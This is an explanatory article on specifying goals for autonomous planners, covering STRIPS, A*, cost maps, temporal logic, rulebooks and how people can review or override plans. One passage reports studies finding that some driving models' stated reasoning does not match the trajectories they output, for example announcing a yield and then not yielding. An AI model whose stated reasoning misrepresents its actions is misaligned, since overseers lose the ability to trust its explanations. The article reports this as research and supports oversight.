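# Specifying goals for autonomous planning systems and human control of the plans they choose

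## How a planner turns a goal and sensor readings into a route

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out their own course of action. A person supplies a goal, such as a delivery address, and the program finds the steps to reach it. These programs route warehouse robots and robotaxis and plan some of the driving of Mars rovers, and language models now do a similar job for software agents. This saves a great deal of work because nobody has to spell out the steps, but the program may choose steps that the person would have refused. Anyone who builds or uses a planner therefore needs to state the goal adequately and keep some control over the resulting plan, and both tasks depend on how the program arrives at a plan.

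### States, actions and goals

A planner takes a goal, a description of the present situation and the available actions, and returns a plan, which is the actions or path it has chosen. A description of the situation at one moment is called a state, and an action changes one state into another. The simplest kind of goal is a condition that some states meet and others do not. A plan lists the steps from one particular starting state, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the machine might get into. For example, directions to the station are a plan, whereas "At every junction, take the road that heads most nearly north" is a policy, which still works after a wrong turn.

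In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls a goal transient if it is over once the machine reaches it, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, and invariant if the machine has to maintain it throughout, such as not colliding with anything. A machine needs both kinds, since a car could avoid collisions by never leaving the garage. In ordinary speech, people tend to state the transient goal and leave out most of the invariants, assuming that any sensible listener will fill them in.

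The usual example of a planner that one can take apart by hand is STRIPS, a program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represented a state as a list of logical statements. ATR(a) means that the robot is at place a, and AT(B, b) means that box B is at place b. The goal is a statement of the same sort: "AT(B, a) and AT(C, a)" asks for both boxes at place a. Each action comes with a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take it, and with two lists of effects. For push(k, m, n), which moves object k from m to n, the description runs:

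- precondition: ATR(m) and AT(k, m)
- statements to delete: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
- statements to add: ATR(n), AT(k, n)

If the robot starts at a, box B at b and box C at c, one plan that works is goto(a, b), push(B, b, a), goto(a, c), push(C, c, a). STRIPS finds such a sequence by working backward from the parts of the goal that are not yet true. It tries to prove the goal from the current list of statements. If the proof fails, the unfinished part shows which statements are missing, and STRIPS picks an action that would add one of them. The precondition of that action becomes a new subgoal, and the process repeats until STRIPS reaches an action whose precondition already holds. The robot does not move during planning. Fikes and Nilsson kept the description of each action separate from the routine that drives the motors, and the planner uses only the description.

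An earlier system needed a separate axiom for each thing that an action does not affect. For driving the robot, it needed one axiom for box B staying where it was, another for box C, and so on. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note that preceded the published paper, replaced these axioms with the convention that an action's description lists what the action changes and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. This makes the search take far less computation. But if pushing a box scratches the floor and nobody listed scratches among the effects, the floor in the planner's model stays unscratched however many boxes are pushed across it. The scratches would be a side effect, a change that the plan causes and the stated goal does not mention.

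The same note gives a small example with an odd result. The robot is at a, box B at b and box C at c, and the goal is to have B at a new place k and C anywhere except c. The resulting plan is goto(a, c), push(C, c, b), push(B, b, k). C ends up at b although the goal didn't require that, which hardly matters with boxes in a laboratory. The search left C's destination open until the next step, pushing B, required the robot to be at b, which fixed the destination as b. (The model allows two boxes to stand on the same spot.)

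### From sensor readings to a map of prices

STRIPS started from a state that someone had supplied. A robot outdoors has to build its own from sensor data, and it has to choose among routes that all reach the goal, so it needs a way to rank them. For example, a delivery robot at one gate of a park may have to take a parcel to the gate on the far side. *Navigation Concepts*, the guide to the widely used open-source robot navigation package Nav2, describes the chain of programs that such a robot runs.

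First, a lidar (a laser rangefinder) measures distances, cameras capture images, and wheel encoders count turns. Dirt, glare and heavy rain degrade all of these readings to some degree. The next program uses the readings to compute a state estimate, the planner's working picture of the world, which may be wrong. Nav2 estimates the robot's position in two parts. Odometry adds up the robot's small movements, along with the error in each one. A positioning system such as GPS, or a program that matches sensor readings to a stored map, then corrects the accumulated drift. If the wheels slip on wet leaves or the GPS signal bounces off a wall, the robot may plan a good route from the wrong starting point. Perception faults can also add obstacles that do not exist, and this happens often enough that Nav2 includes a routine for clearing the map.

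The state estimate then goes into a cost map, a grid in which each cell has a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The number is high near obstacles and low on open ground. Adding up the cells along a route gives a simple cost function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible plan so that the planner can look for the smallest. (Some planners instead maximise a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.) People can also mark up the map, for example by drawing keep-out zones, areas with a speed limit and preferred lanes in Nav2. A keep-out zone acts as a hard constraint, a condition that no acceptable plan may break. A higher number on a cell acts as a soft constraint, which a plan may break, though doing so raises its total.

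The cost map can be wrong even when every sensor reading is right. Here is the park, with A and B for the gates, P for paved path, L for lawn, F for flowerbed and W for a pond that the robot cannot enter:

```
F F F F F F F F B P
A L L L L L L L L P
P W W W W W W W W P
P P P P P P P P P P
```

The robot can move up, down, left or right. The paved path around the pond is 14 cells long at a cost of 1 per cell, for a total of 14. Whoever set the costs gave the lawn 2 per cell to account for wear on the grass, so crossing its 8 cells costs 16. They overlooked the flowerbed, where the lidar correctly detects flat ground with no obstacles. Its 8 cells therefore have the default cost of 1, for a total of 8. As with effects in STRIPS, the planner treats anything left out of the description as harmless.

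### Searching the map

The standard method for finding the cheapest route over such a grid is A* (pronounced "A star"). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, defined it by way of a number for each cell n:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the lowest cost found so far for a route from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. For a road map, the paper suggests using the straight-line distance to the destination, because no road can be shorter than that. The search keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet continued from. It takes the open cell with the lowest f. If that is a goal cell, the search stops. Otherwise it computes f for each neighbouring cell, adds the neighbours to the list (including any it had already continued from but has now reached at a lower cost), and picks again.

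In the park, let h be the fewest cells that the robot still has to enter before it stands next to gate B, at the lowest price of 1 per cell. The last step, onto the gate itself, is the same for every route, so the count leaves it out and any cell that touches the gate counts as a goal cell. From gate A the robot has three ways to go:

| Cell next to gate A | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flowerbed cell | 1 | 7 | 8 |
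| First lawn cell | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| First paved cell | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The flowerbed cell has the lowest f, so the search continues from there. The next flowerbed cell has g = 2 and h = 6, so its f is also 8. f stays at 8 along the row because each step adds 1 to g and subtracts 1 from h. The lawn cells underneath have f values of 9 or 11 and stay on the list. At the eighth flowerbed cell h is 0, and the search stops with a route that costs 8. It has computed f for one of the fourteen paved cells and has not continued from any of them.

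Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always returns a route with the lowest total weight, given the weights on the map, provided that h never overestimates and every step has at least some fixed positive weight. Suppose the search were about to stop at a goal cell it had reached by a route with a higher total weight than the best one. Some cell on the best route would still be open, and its f could not exceed the best route's total weight, because its g is exact and its h is no more than the true remainder. That f would be lower than the goal cell's f, so the search would have taken the open cell first. They also proved, under a further mild assumption, that A* examines no more cells than it needs to give this guarantee.

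A more thorough search, with h set to 0 everywhere so that it spreads out evenly and tries the paved cells too, would still return the route through the flowerbed. Giving the flowerbed cells a higher weight would change the route. The planner chooses the flowerbed as long as each of its cells has a weight below 1.75, which is 14 divided by 8. At 2, the weight of lawn, the robot would go round by the path.

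### From a route to motion, and back again

A route over a grid is a series of squares with right-angled corners, which a smoother turns into a curve that the robot can follow. Nav2 smooths the route in a separate stage because the search criteria are usually cruder than reality. Its smoothers can also move the curve away from obstacles and cells with high penalties. A poorly designed smoother can cut a corner across ground that the search had avoided. Smoothing also doesn't correct a penalty that was set wrong, so in the park the curve would still run through the tulips.

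A controller then turns the curve into speeds and turning rates for the wheels, and here many machines use receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model predictive control. At each moment t the controller takes the current state estimate x and looks for the controls u that minimise the cost over the next H steps, plus an estimate V of everything after that:

c(xₜ, uₜ) + c(xₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁) + … + c(xₜ₊H₋₁, uₜ₊H₋₁) + V(xₜ₊H)

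The controller carries out only the first control, uₜ, then measures again and re-solves the whole problem. This lets it correct for small surprises, such as a slipping wheel or a dog crossing the path. It depends on V, its estimate of what lies beyond the steps it computes. If it can compute only three cells ahead and V is poor, it will drive into a dead end, so the route from the search usually supplies V. Replanning also affects supervision, because the machine executes only a fraction of a second of the trajectory a person approves on the screen before it computes another.

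When small corrections are not enough, the robot replans, computing a new plan during execution because the state estimate or the goal has changed. Nav2 also provides recovery behaviours for a robot that is stuck, such as backing up or turning on the spot, and can message a human operator as a last resort. Replanning is limited by the quality of the new information. In unfamiliar terrain, a robot commonly assumes that unobserved ground is clear and replans at each obstacle it meets. This is a sensible default for exploring, but it can send the robot toward a wall that its sensors have not yet detected.

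All of this treats the state estimate as a single best guess. A planner that handles uncertainty properly works instead with a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state s that might be the true one. After an action a and a sensor reading o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The new b(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), which is how well s′ explains the reading times how likely the action was to lead there. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the park keeper has fenced off the flowerbed, and a barrier may stand across the path after its sixth paved cell. A robot that meets the barrier incurs a cost of 6 to reach it, 6 to return to the gate and 16 to cross the lawn, for a total of 28. If the chance of a barrier is 10%, the path's expected cost is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 28 = 15.4, which is lower than the lawn's 16. At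 20% it is 16.8, so the robot takes the lawn. The costs on the map are the same in both cases, so somebody who wants to know why the robot is on the grass would have to look at its beliefs. Exact planning over beliefs takes so much computation that most robots use approximations or the best guess.

### Planners that learn the whole chain

The chain so far is modular, meaning that separate programs pass results to each other. A person can read most of these results. For example, to find out why the robot crossed the tulips, an engineer can open the cost map and see that the cell there has a value of 1.

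End-to-end planners replace most of the chain with a neural network that learns from recorded driving. Nobody has to design the interfaces between the parts by hand, and training can improve all the parts together. *AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source driving model from the Robotaxi Working Group of the Autoware Foundation, is a small, well-documented example. It receives images from six cameras over the last 3.5 seconds, a map of the surroundings, the selected route, and 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion. It returns an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and a simple formula for vehicle motion turns these 64 pairs of numbers into a path.

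An inspector can display all the network's inputs, draw the path it outputs, and read its source code. Internally, the network keeps a 300-by-200 grid of the ground around the car. Unlike in a cost map, each cell holds 256 learned numbers, none of which is a penalty for driving there that someone could look up and correct. To keep such a planner off a flowerbed, people would have to change the input map or route, train the network on other examples, or check the path after the network outputs it.

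The published results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Over three seconds, the predicted path deviated from the human driver's by 0.745 metres on average and by 2.020 metres at the end. This was an open-loop test, in which the model's output is compared with a recorded drive and never moves the car, so the model never has to recover from its mistakes. The route it received had been fitted to the recorded drive afterwards, which gave the model part of the answer. *AutoE2E* acknowledges both limitations and claims no validated closed-loop driving.

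Other learned planners output some text that an inspector can read. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes camera images and the car's recent motion and outputs a short passage of reasoning (what the car will do and what in the scene is the reason), followed by 64 waypoints. NVIDIA found that it left the road 35% less often in closed-loop simulation, where the car moves and the scene responds, and planned better on hard cases than a version that produced only trajectories. NVIDIA (2026) now lists three models in the family. One of them, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, and also produces a trajectory and a reasoning trace.

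The text doesn't necessarily explain the driving, even though training with it may well improve the driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the direction a model announced with the side where its trajectory ended up. For the two Alpamayo models tested, an announced left or right carried almost no information about where the path went, in sharp contrast to AutoVLA. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns more generally that, unless training penalises the mismatch, a model can state that it will yield to a pedestrian and output a path that does not. NVIDIA did train for agreement, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 37% improvement, but that relative gain doesn't show how well text and path matched to begin with. For now, the path drawn on the map is better evidence of the plan than the text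 beside it. The Autoware group left language out of its model partly for this reason.

The robotaxi company Waymo combines learned and explicit representations. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange learned numbers, as in an end-to-end system, but which also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in explicit form. A separate onboard program uses this kind of explicit information to check each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this separate layer "non-negotiable" and warns of "black box failures" in designs that go straight from pixels to steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, says that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh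 button. Waymo is criticising its competitors here, and neither of its posts reports how often the checking layer rejects a trajectory or how often those rejections are correct, so the posts don't show how much safety the layer adds.

Observers disagree about which way the field is moving. *Alpamayo-R1* says the industry is increasingly adopting end-to-end systems, while Sifakis finds growing interest in leaving them for modular ones. Part of the disagreement is over what "modular" means. NVIDIA also calls its own design modular, because a developer can swap one language model for another. But the modules still exchange mostly learned encodings, so an engineer may be able to replace a part that a passenger or accident investigator cannot read.

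### Where people can step in

In any design, people can intervene when they set the goal, when the planner proposes a plan, and while the plan runs. In the park, setting the goal well would mean adding a penalty for crossing the flowerbed or a keep-out zone around it. Such requirements can also be written in stricter notations, such as temporal logic and ranked lists of rules. Intervening at this stage takes the least effort but the most foresight, since somebody has to think of the flowers before any robot has gone near them.

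Once a planner has produced a plan, a person only has to recognise a mistake in it. If a route across a park leaves the path, someone looking at the map can ask why or redraw it, much as engineers on Earth check a Mars rover's drive before it starts. This works because the route stays on the screen for as long as the person needs. A planner like *AutoE2E* is designed to issue ten proposals a second, each reaching 6.4 seconds ahead. No person can review proposals at that rate, but another program can.

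While the plan runs, a person can stop it or replace part of it with an instruction called an override. A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler program, checks each action and can block it. By then the state of the world has also changed. If a passer-by presses the stop button when the robot is four cells into the flowerbed, the robot stops among the tulips and still has to drive out.

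## Ways to write down a goal

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle on a two-lane road. The car can wait for the tow truck or cross the centre line and drive round. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross, though few could state the rule they were following. A planner needs that rule in a notation it can compute with, and the available notations differ considerably in which goals a person can express.

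### Conditions to reach and conditions to keep

A goal in STRIPS was a list of statements that had to be true once the plan had run. Many planners still take goals in this form, often in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 so that competing planners could work on the same problems. A PDDL user writes one description of the available actions and another of the objects, the starting state and the goal. For the car, the goal might be a single statement that it is at its destination. Such a list can specify the final state in any detail, but it doesn't distinguish between ways of getting there. A plan in which the car drives the whole way on the wrong side of the road meets the goal as fully as one in which it keeps to its lane.

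Sifakis calls keeping to the lane an invariant goal, and a condition on the final state cannot express it. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed an extension that lets users put conditions on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Users can require a condition to hold always, sometime or at most once, among other options. These operators also show that the word "reach" is ambiguous, because a lorry that has to be at the depot at the end must finish there, while one that has to be there sometime can drive in and straight out again.

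### Hard and soft constraints

Gerevini and Long's conditions can be strong or soft. A strong condition is a hard constraint, so the planner discards every plan that breaks it. This works well as long as at least one plan remains. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. Either keeping to the limit or keeping up with the traffic may raise the risk of an accident. A planner that treats both the limit and the safety margins as hard constraints may find no acceptable plan, even though the car is moving at highway speed and has to do something.

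A planner may break a soft condition, which PDDL calls a preference, but doing so adds a penalty to the plan. In a delivery example on the reference site planning.wiki, the penalty is 10 for not visiting London before Glasgow and 5 for leaving the lorry away from the depot at the end. If the planner can satisfy only one of these preferences, it visits the cities in the right order. But if the depot preference applied separately to each lorry in a fleet, leaving three lorries away from the depot would add 15, and the planner would give up the order of the cities to bring them back. It would do so even though the person who chose 10 and 5 may have meant only that the order matters more.

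### Why weights mislead

Weights cause the same trouble behind the broken-down vehicle. Let the cost of a plan be

seconds lost + w × seconds over the line

Driving round puts the car over the line for 5 seconds, and for simplicity we assume it loses no time. If the road will clear in 60 seconds, the penalty is 60 for waiting and 5w for crossing, so the planner crosses as long as w is below 12. An engineer testing this case might settle on w = 10, which makes the penalty for crossing 50. The next day the tow truck is quicker, and the wait is only 40 seconds. The penalty for crossing is still 50, so the car now waits, although nobody's priorities have changed.

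The planner's arithmetic is correct. At w = 10, one second over the line counts as much as ten seconds of delay, and the switch is right for somebody who holds exactly that view. But the engineer chose 10 because it made the car do the right thing in one test, and any other value below 12 would have passed that test too. At w = 1, the car would cross the line to save 6 seconds. Somebody else may believe that getting past a breakdown matters more than the line, provided the road is clear. No value of w above zero expresses that belief, because a short enough wait always reverses the choice.

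A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. In the 40-second case, suppose the car could creep past, losing 24 seconds and spending 3 over the line, for a total of 24 + 3w. That total is lower than the total for waiting only if w is below 5⅓, and lower than the total for crossing at once only if w is above 12. No value of w meets both conditions, so the planner never creeps past, even though some people would choose to. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known faults of weighted sums. It adds that weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people misinterpret them, and that quantities in different units often need rescaling before anyone can weigh them.

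### Temporal logic and its scores

Temporal logic is a family of notations for statements about what happens over time. Its best-known member, linear temporal logic, classes each plan as either satisfying a formula or not. That suits checking, but a planner searching for a better plan also needs to know how badly the present one fails. Signal temporal logic (STL) supplies a number for this. Its main operators are:

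- **G** φ ("globally"): φ holds at every moment.
- **F** φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment.
- φ **U** ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ holds until then.
- **O** φ ("once"): φ holds now or held at some earlier moment.

The operator G expresses a condition to maintain, and F expresses a condition to reach. A subscript restricts an operator to a stretch of time. Formulas can also use the logical signs ∧ (and), ¬ (not) and ⟹ (if … then). For the broken-down vehicle, Halder and colleagues write three formulas: G(¬collision), F(make progress) and G(within left boundary ∧ within right boundary).

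Real traffic rules have exceptions, which make the formulas longer. This is the rule on following distance that Halder and colleagues apply to every other road user, with the names of its conditions shortened:

G((same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O₍₀,₁₀₎(cutting in ∧ O₍₁,₁₎(¬cutting in))) ⟹ safe distance)

The formula means that, at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead of the car in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last ten time steps, the car keeps a safe distance from it. The inner part of the formula identifies the start of the manoeuvre, when the vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so one step earlier. A time step in the tests lasts 0.2 seconds, so the car has two seconds to restore a safe distance after another vehicle begins to cut in.

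STL gives a plan a number called its robustness, which is positive when the plan satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the plan violates it. For a basic condition such as speed ≤ 50 km/h, robustness is the margin, so speeds of 44, 53 and 48 at three moments give 6, −3 and 2. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over time and F the largest, so G(speed ≤ 50) has a robustness of −3 here. For "φ until ψ", the calculation takes each moment at which ψ might come true, finds the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then, and keeps the largest result.

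Because G takes the worst moment, a car that strays a metre over the line and returns at once gets the same score as one that strays a metre and stays there. Joining several requirements with "and" causes another problem, because the score is then the smallest value, whatever that value measures. A car that is 3 km/h over the limit and 1 metre out of its lane scores −3, and the metre has no effect on the score. The joined formula also doesn't mark a collision as worse than a touch of the line. Wongpiromsarn makes this criticism of planning methods that combine all the requirements into one formula.

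### Rules in order of priority

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) kept the requirements separate and ranked them. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars. They defined a rule as a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x) of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, a ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In Wongpiromsarn's examples, avoiding collisions ranks above using the indicator correctly, while staying on the drivable surface and respecting lane direction might tie. Protecting property and protecting animals might be unranked relative to each other.

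The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). That is, any rule on which x does worse must be outranked by one on which it does better. If one of every two rules outranks the other, this becomes lexicographic comparison, in which the planner compares two plans on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. A ranking can also accommodate the older methods, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the special case in which every rule has equal rank.

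If avoiding collisions ranks above avoiding delay, and avoiding delay ranks above keeping to the lane, waiting 60 seconds scores (0, 60, 0) and crossing the line scores (0, 0, 5). The two tie on collisions and crossing has less delay, so the planner chooses crossing without comparing the third number. It also chooses crossing over waiting 40 seconds, which scores (0, 40, 0). If a lorry is coming the other way, crossing scores (1, 0, 5) and the car waits, because crossing is worse on the top rule. Somebody who cares more about the line than about delay can swap the two lower rules, and the car then waits whether or not a lorry is coming.

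Censi and colleagues warn against scoring violations of a speed limit as 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, because a car that has to exceed the limit briefly then has no reason to slow down again. They suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision with a person, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision brakes as hard as it can. They do not treat any outcome as infeasible, because a car whose options are all terrible still has to pick the least terrible one. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses 25 rules on numbered priority levels. Coming within 0.625 metres of a pedestrian or cyclist is on level 10, and coming that close to a vehicle is on level 9. Its evaluator records for each moment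 only whether the car has broken a rule, so at that moment passing within 0.625 metres of a cyclist counts the same as hitting one.

### Searching for the least bad plan

Minimum-violation planning is the search for a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible, in order of priority. The standard method finds the best achievable score on the top rule, makes that score a hard constraint, optimises the second rule within it, and so on down the list. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, use a related scheme that starts with every rule in force and, if no plan exists, relaxes rules according to their priority until one does. They also use it to grade completed drives, failing a drive if their program can find another that violates the ranked rules less.

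Going through the rules one at a time is slow, and Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that each stage ignores the rules below it and can settle on a poor solution. When scores vary continuously, the ranking cannot be converted into a single number for an ordinary optimiser to minimise. Suppose such a number existed for two rules. For each value x of the top score, plans scoring (x, 0) and (x, 1) would need different numbers, with a gap between them, and the gaps for different values of x could not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of x. But fractions can be listed one after another and real numbers cannot. Penlington and colleagues instead use a weighted sum in which the weights of the lower rules shrink at different rates as the optimiser runs. Their method did better than the rule-by-rule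 one in a driving case study, though their convergence guarantee covers only the top rule.

Halder and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Munich, the car-parts maker ZF and a university in Konstanz, instead make the scores discrete. They write each rule in STL and take the amount by which its robustness falls below zero as the violation. They then sort the violations into a limited number of intervals, so that each rule's score becomes a small whole number, and write the whole numbers side by side in binary with the most important rule on the left. The result is a single number:

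s = c₁ · 2^B₁ + c₂ · 2^B₂ + … + c_N

Here cᵢ is the whole-number score on rule i, and Bᵢ is the number of binary digits that all the lower-ranked rules need together. With the broken-down vehicle, the collision score can be 0 or 1, the progress score runs from 0 to 6 and the lane score from 0 to 3. That makes s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. Halder and colleagues work it out for five plans:

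| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives round and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Drives round, does not get back into its lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest, does not get back into its lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is a weighted sum with weights of 32, 4 and 1. It respects the ranking because the two lower-ranked scores, once weighted, add up to at most 27, which is less than the 32 added by one collision. This is possible because the scores are whole numbers with an upper limit, and the argument about gaps doesn't apply to such scores.

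Halder and colleagues also replace the standard robustness of each basic condition with a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration, so that a brief violation scores better than a long one. A weight balances the two, but it applies within a single rule and cannot change the ranking. To find the plan with the lowest s, their program draws about a thousand random variations on a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, simulates each, shifts the sequence toward the variations with low scores and repeats. Over 20 rounds it makes the variations smaller and fewer, then returns the best plan it found.

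The program is meant as a fallback for when an ordinary planner has failed to find a plan that keeps every rule. Because its plans break rules by design, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve each one, with a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in case a plan is rejected.

The driving tests used 12 rules, which cover, from highest to lowest rank, the car's physical limits, collisions, making way for ambulances, distances to other vehicles, keeping in lane, priority at junctions, speed, traffic flow, comfort and the schedule. The first two rules have yes-or-no scores and each of the others has 31 intervals of violation, so s takes up 52 bits. In one simulated left turn at a busy junction, an ambulance approaches from behind and an impatient driver cuts in. The car moves aside, returns to its lane, starts to cross, brakes hard for the other driver and then follows.

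The main comparison used 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. The rule-by-rule method found no feasible plan in 51.3% of them. In the rest, the two methods produced plans of nearly identical quality, but the rule-by-rule method averaged 4.9 seconds and the new one averaged 0.38 seconds. The team also ran five other optimisers on the same single number, and its own optimiser did at least as well as each of them in 74% to 93% of scenarios.

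The gain in speed is large, and it comes from solving one problem instead of twelve. The failure rate is weaker evidence, because the team built the rule-by-rule version on its own random sampler, which throws away samples that break a constraint. A different solver might have failed less often. The program is also not yet fast enough for the road. It takes 0.38 seconds per plan on a workstation processor, but the car needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds. Each plan looks only 3 seconds ahead and assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. All the tests were simulations that compared ways of solving the same ranked problem. None of them compared ranked rules with well-tuned weights, so the case against weights still rests on examples like the one with the tow truck.

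### Plans that the ranking cannot compare

When some rules are not ranked against each other, a rulebook may not determine which plan is best. Censi and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the road and four plans. Plan a runs into the obstacle, plan b squeezes past it within the lane, and plans c and d cross the lane boundary to leave more room, with d longer than c. Not running into the obstacle ranks highest, and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Staying in lane and leaving room around the obstacle both rank in the middle, but neither is ranked above the other. Plans b and c are then both better than a, and c is better than d, but the rulebook does not rank b against c.

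Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave developers to fill the gaps. For example, ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best plan, and the opposite order makes c the best. Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities in this way never overturns a strict preference already in the rulebook. This works well for someone writing a regulation, but the car still has to follow one path. If nobody has filled a gap, the details of the search determine which path it follows, much as they determined where STRIPS left box C. Xiao and colleagues therefore allow ties but no gaps, and Halder and colleagues allow neither. Both choices require somebody to rank requirements even where people may have no settled view about their relative importance.

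### Small gains and large losses

A more serious weakness of strict ranking is that any gain on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on a lower one. If avoiding delay ranks above keeping in lane, the car behind the breakdown crosses the line to save one second as well as to save 60. Halder and colleagues give the case of two plans that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. Strict comparison picks the plan with 100 on the lower rule because it is a thousandth better on the higher one. Their 12-rule list places keeping in lane above the schedule, so a planner that followed it strictly would sit behind the broken-down vehicle for ever. Censi and colleagues describe a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so that a car with no time to stop hits an object in its own lane rather than swerving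 into oncoming traffic. A car that applied this rulebook strictly would also accept a severe crash that was somebody else's fault to avoid a scratch that was its own.

Halder and colleagues group scores into fixed intervals to make the ranking less sensitive to tiny differences. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same interval, the plans tie on the higher rule and the lower one decides. Fixed intervals are also safer than ignoring differences below some size, which can leave no best plan. Suppose the planner ignored differences in delay of less than a second, and compared plans that score (0, 3), (0.8, 2) and (1.6, 1) for delay and time over the line. The second would beat the first, the third would beat the second, and the first would beat the third. Fixed intervals cannot produce such a cycle, but two nearly equal scores may still fall on either side of a boundary. The team found that finer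 intervals bring the result closer to the strict ranking, which also makes it more sensitive to tiny differences again. Someone must also choose the width of the intervals, and the team set their range by hand for ten of the twelve rules.

Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a threshold, below which all plans count as equally acceptable. With a threshold of 15 seconds on delay, the car waits out a one-second hold-up but drives round one that lasts 40 or 60 seconds. Somebody has to pick the threshold, as with w, but the threshold is easier to discuss. A traffic authority can debate whether 15 seconds is a reasonable wait, whereas few people have an opinion on how many seconds of delay equal one second over a line.

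Another of Wongpiromsarn's examples shows that thresholds can matter as much as the ranking. A car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches people walking on the pavement, one of whom might step into the road. The probabilities are invented, but they realistically account for the chance that somebody will take the car slowing down as an invitation to cross.

| Plan | Chance of a collision | Impact speed | Other rules broken |
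|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | about 13 m/s | traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep going, 1 m out of lane | 0 | – | lane keeping |

The ranking stays the same throughout, with collisions first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort below. If the collision rule allows a probability of up to 0.1%, the car keeps going. If the limit is any lower, the car brakes to a stop, or moves over if the lane rule allows a metre of deviation. If the collision rule instead limits the worst-case impact speed, allowing 13 metres per second but not 15, the car brakes gently, although this makes a collision ten times as likely. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best for everyone and that the method at least makes the reasons for a choice explicit. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, provided that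 people read the thresholds as carefully as the ranking.

### Whether people can read the formulas

Advocates of temporal logic often say that people can read it and so check what a machine will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the authors. They then tested 62 people, some trained in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team written in signal temporal logic (STL). Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

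Participants were right 45% of the time. Translating the symbols into English or laying them out as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were highly confident and no less confident when they were wrong.

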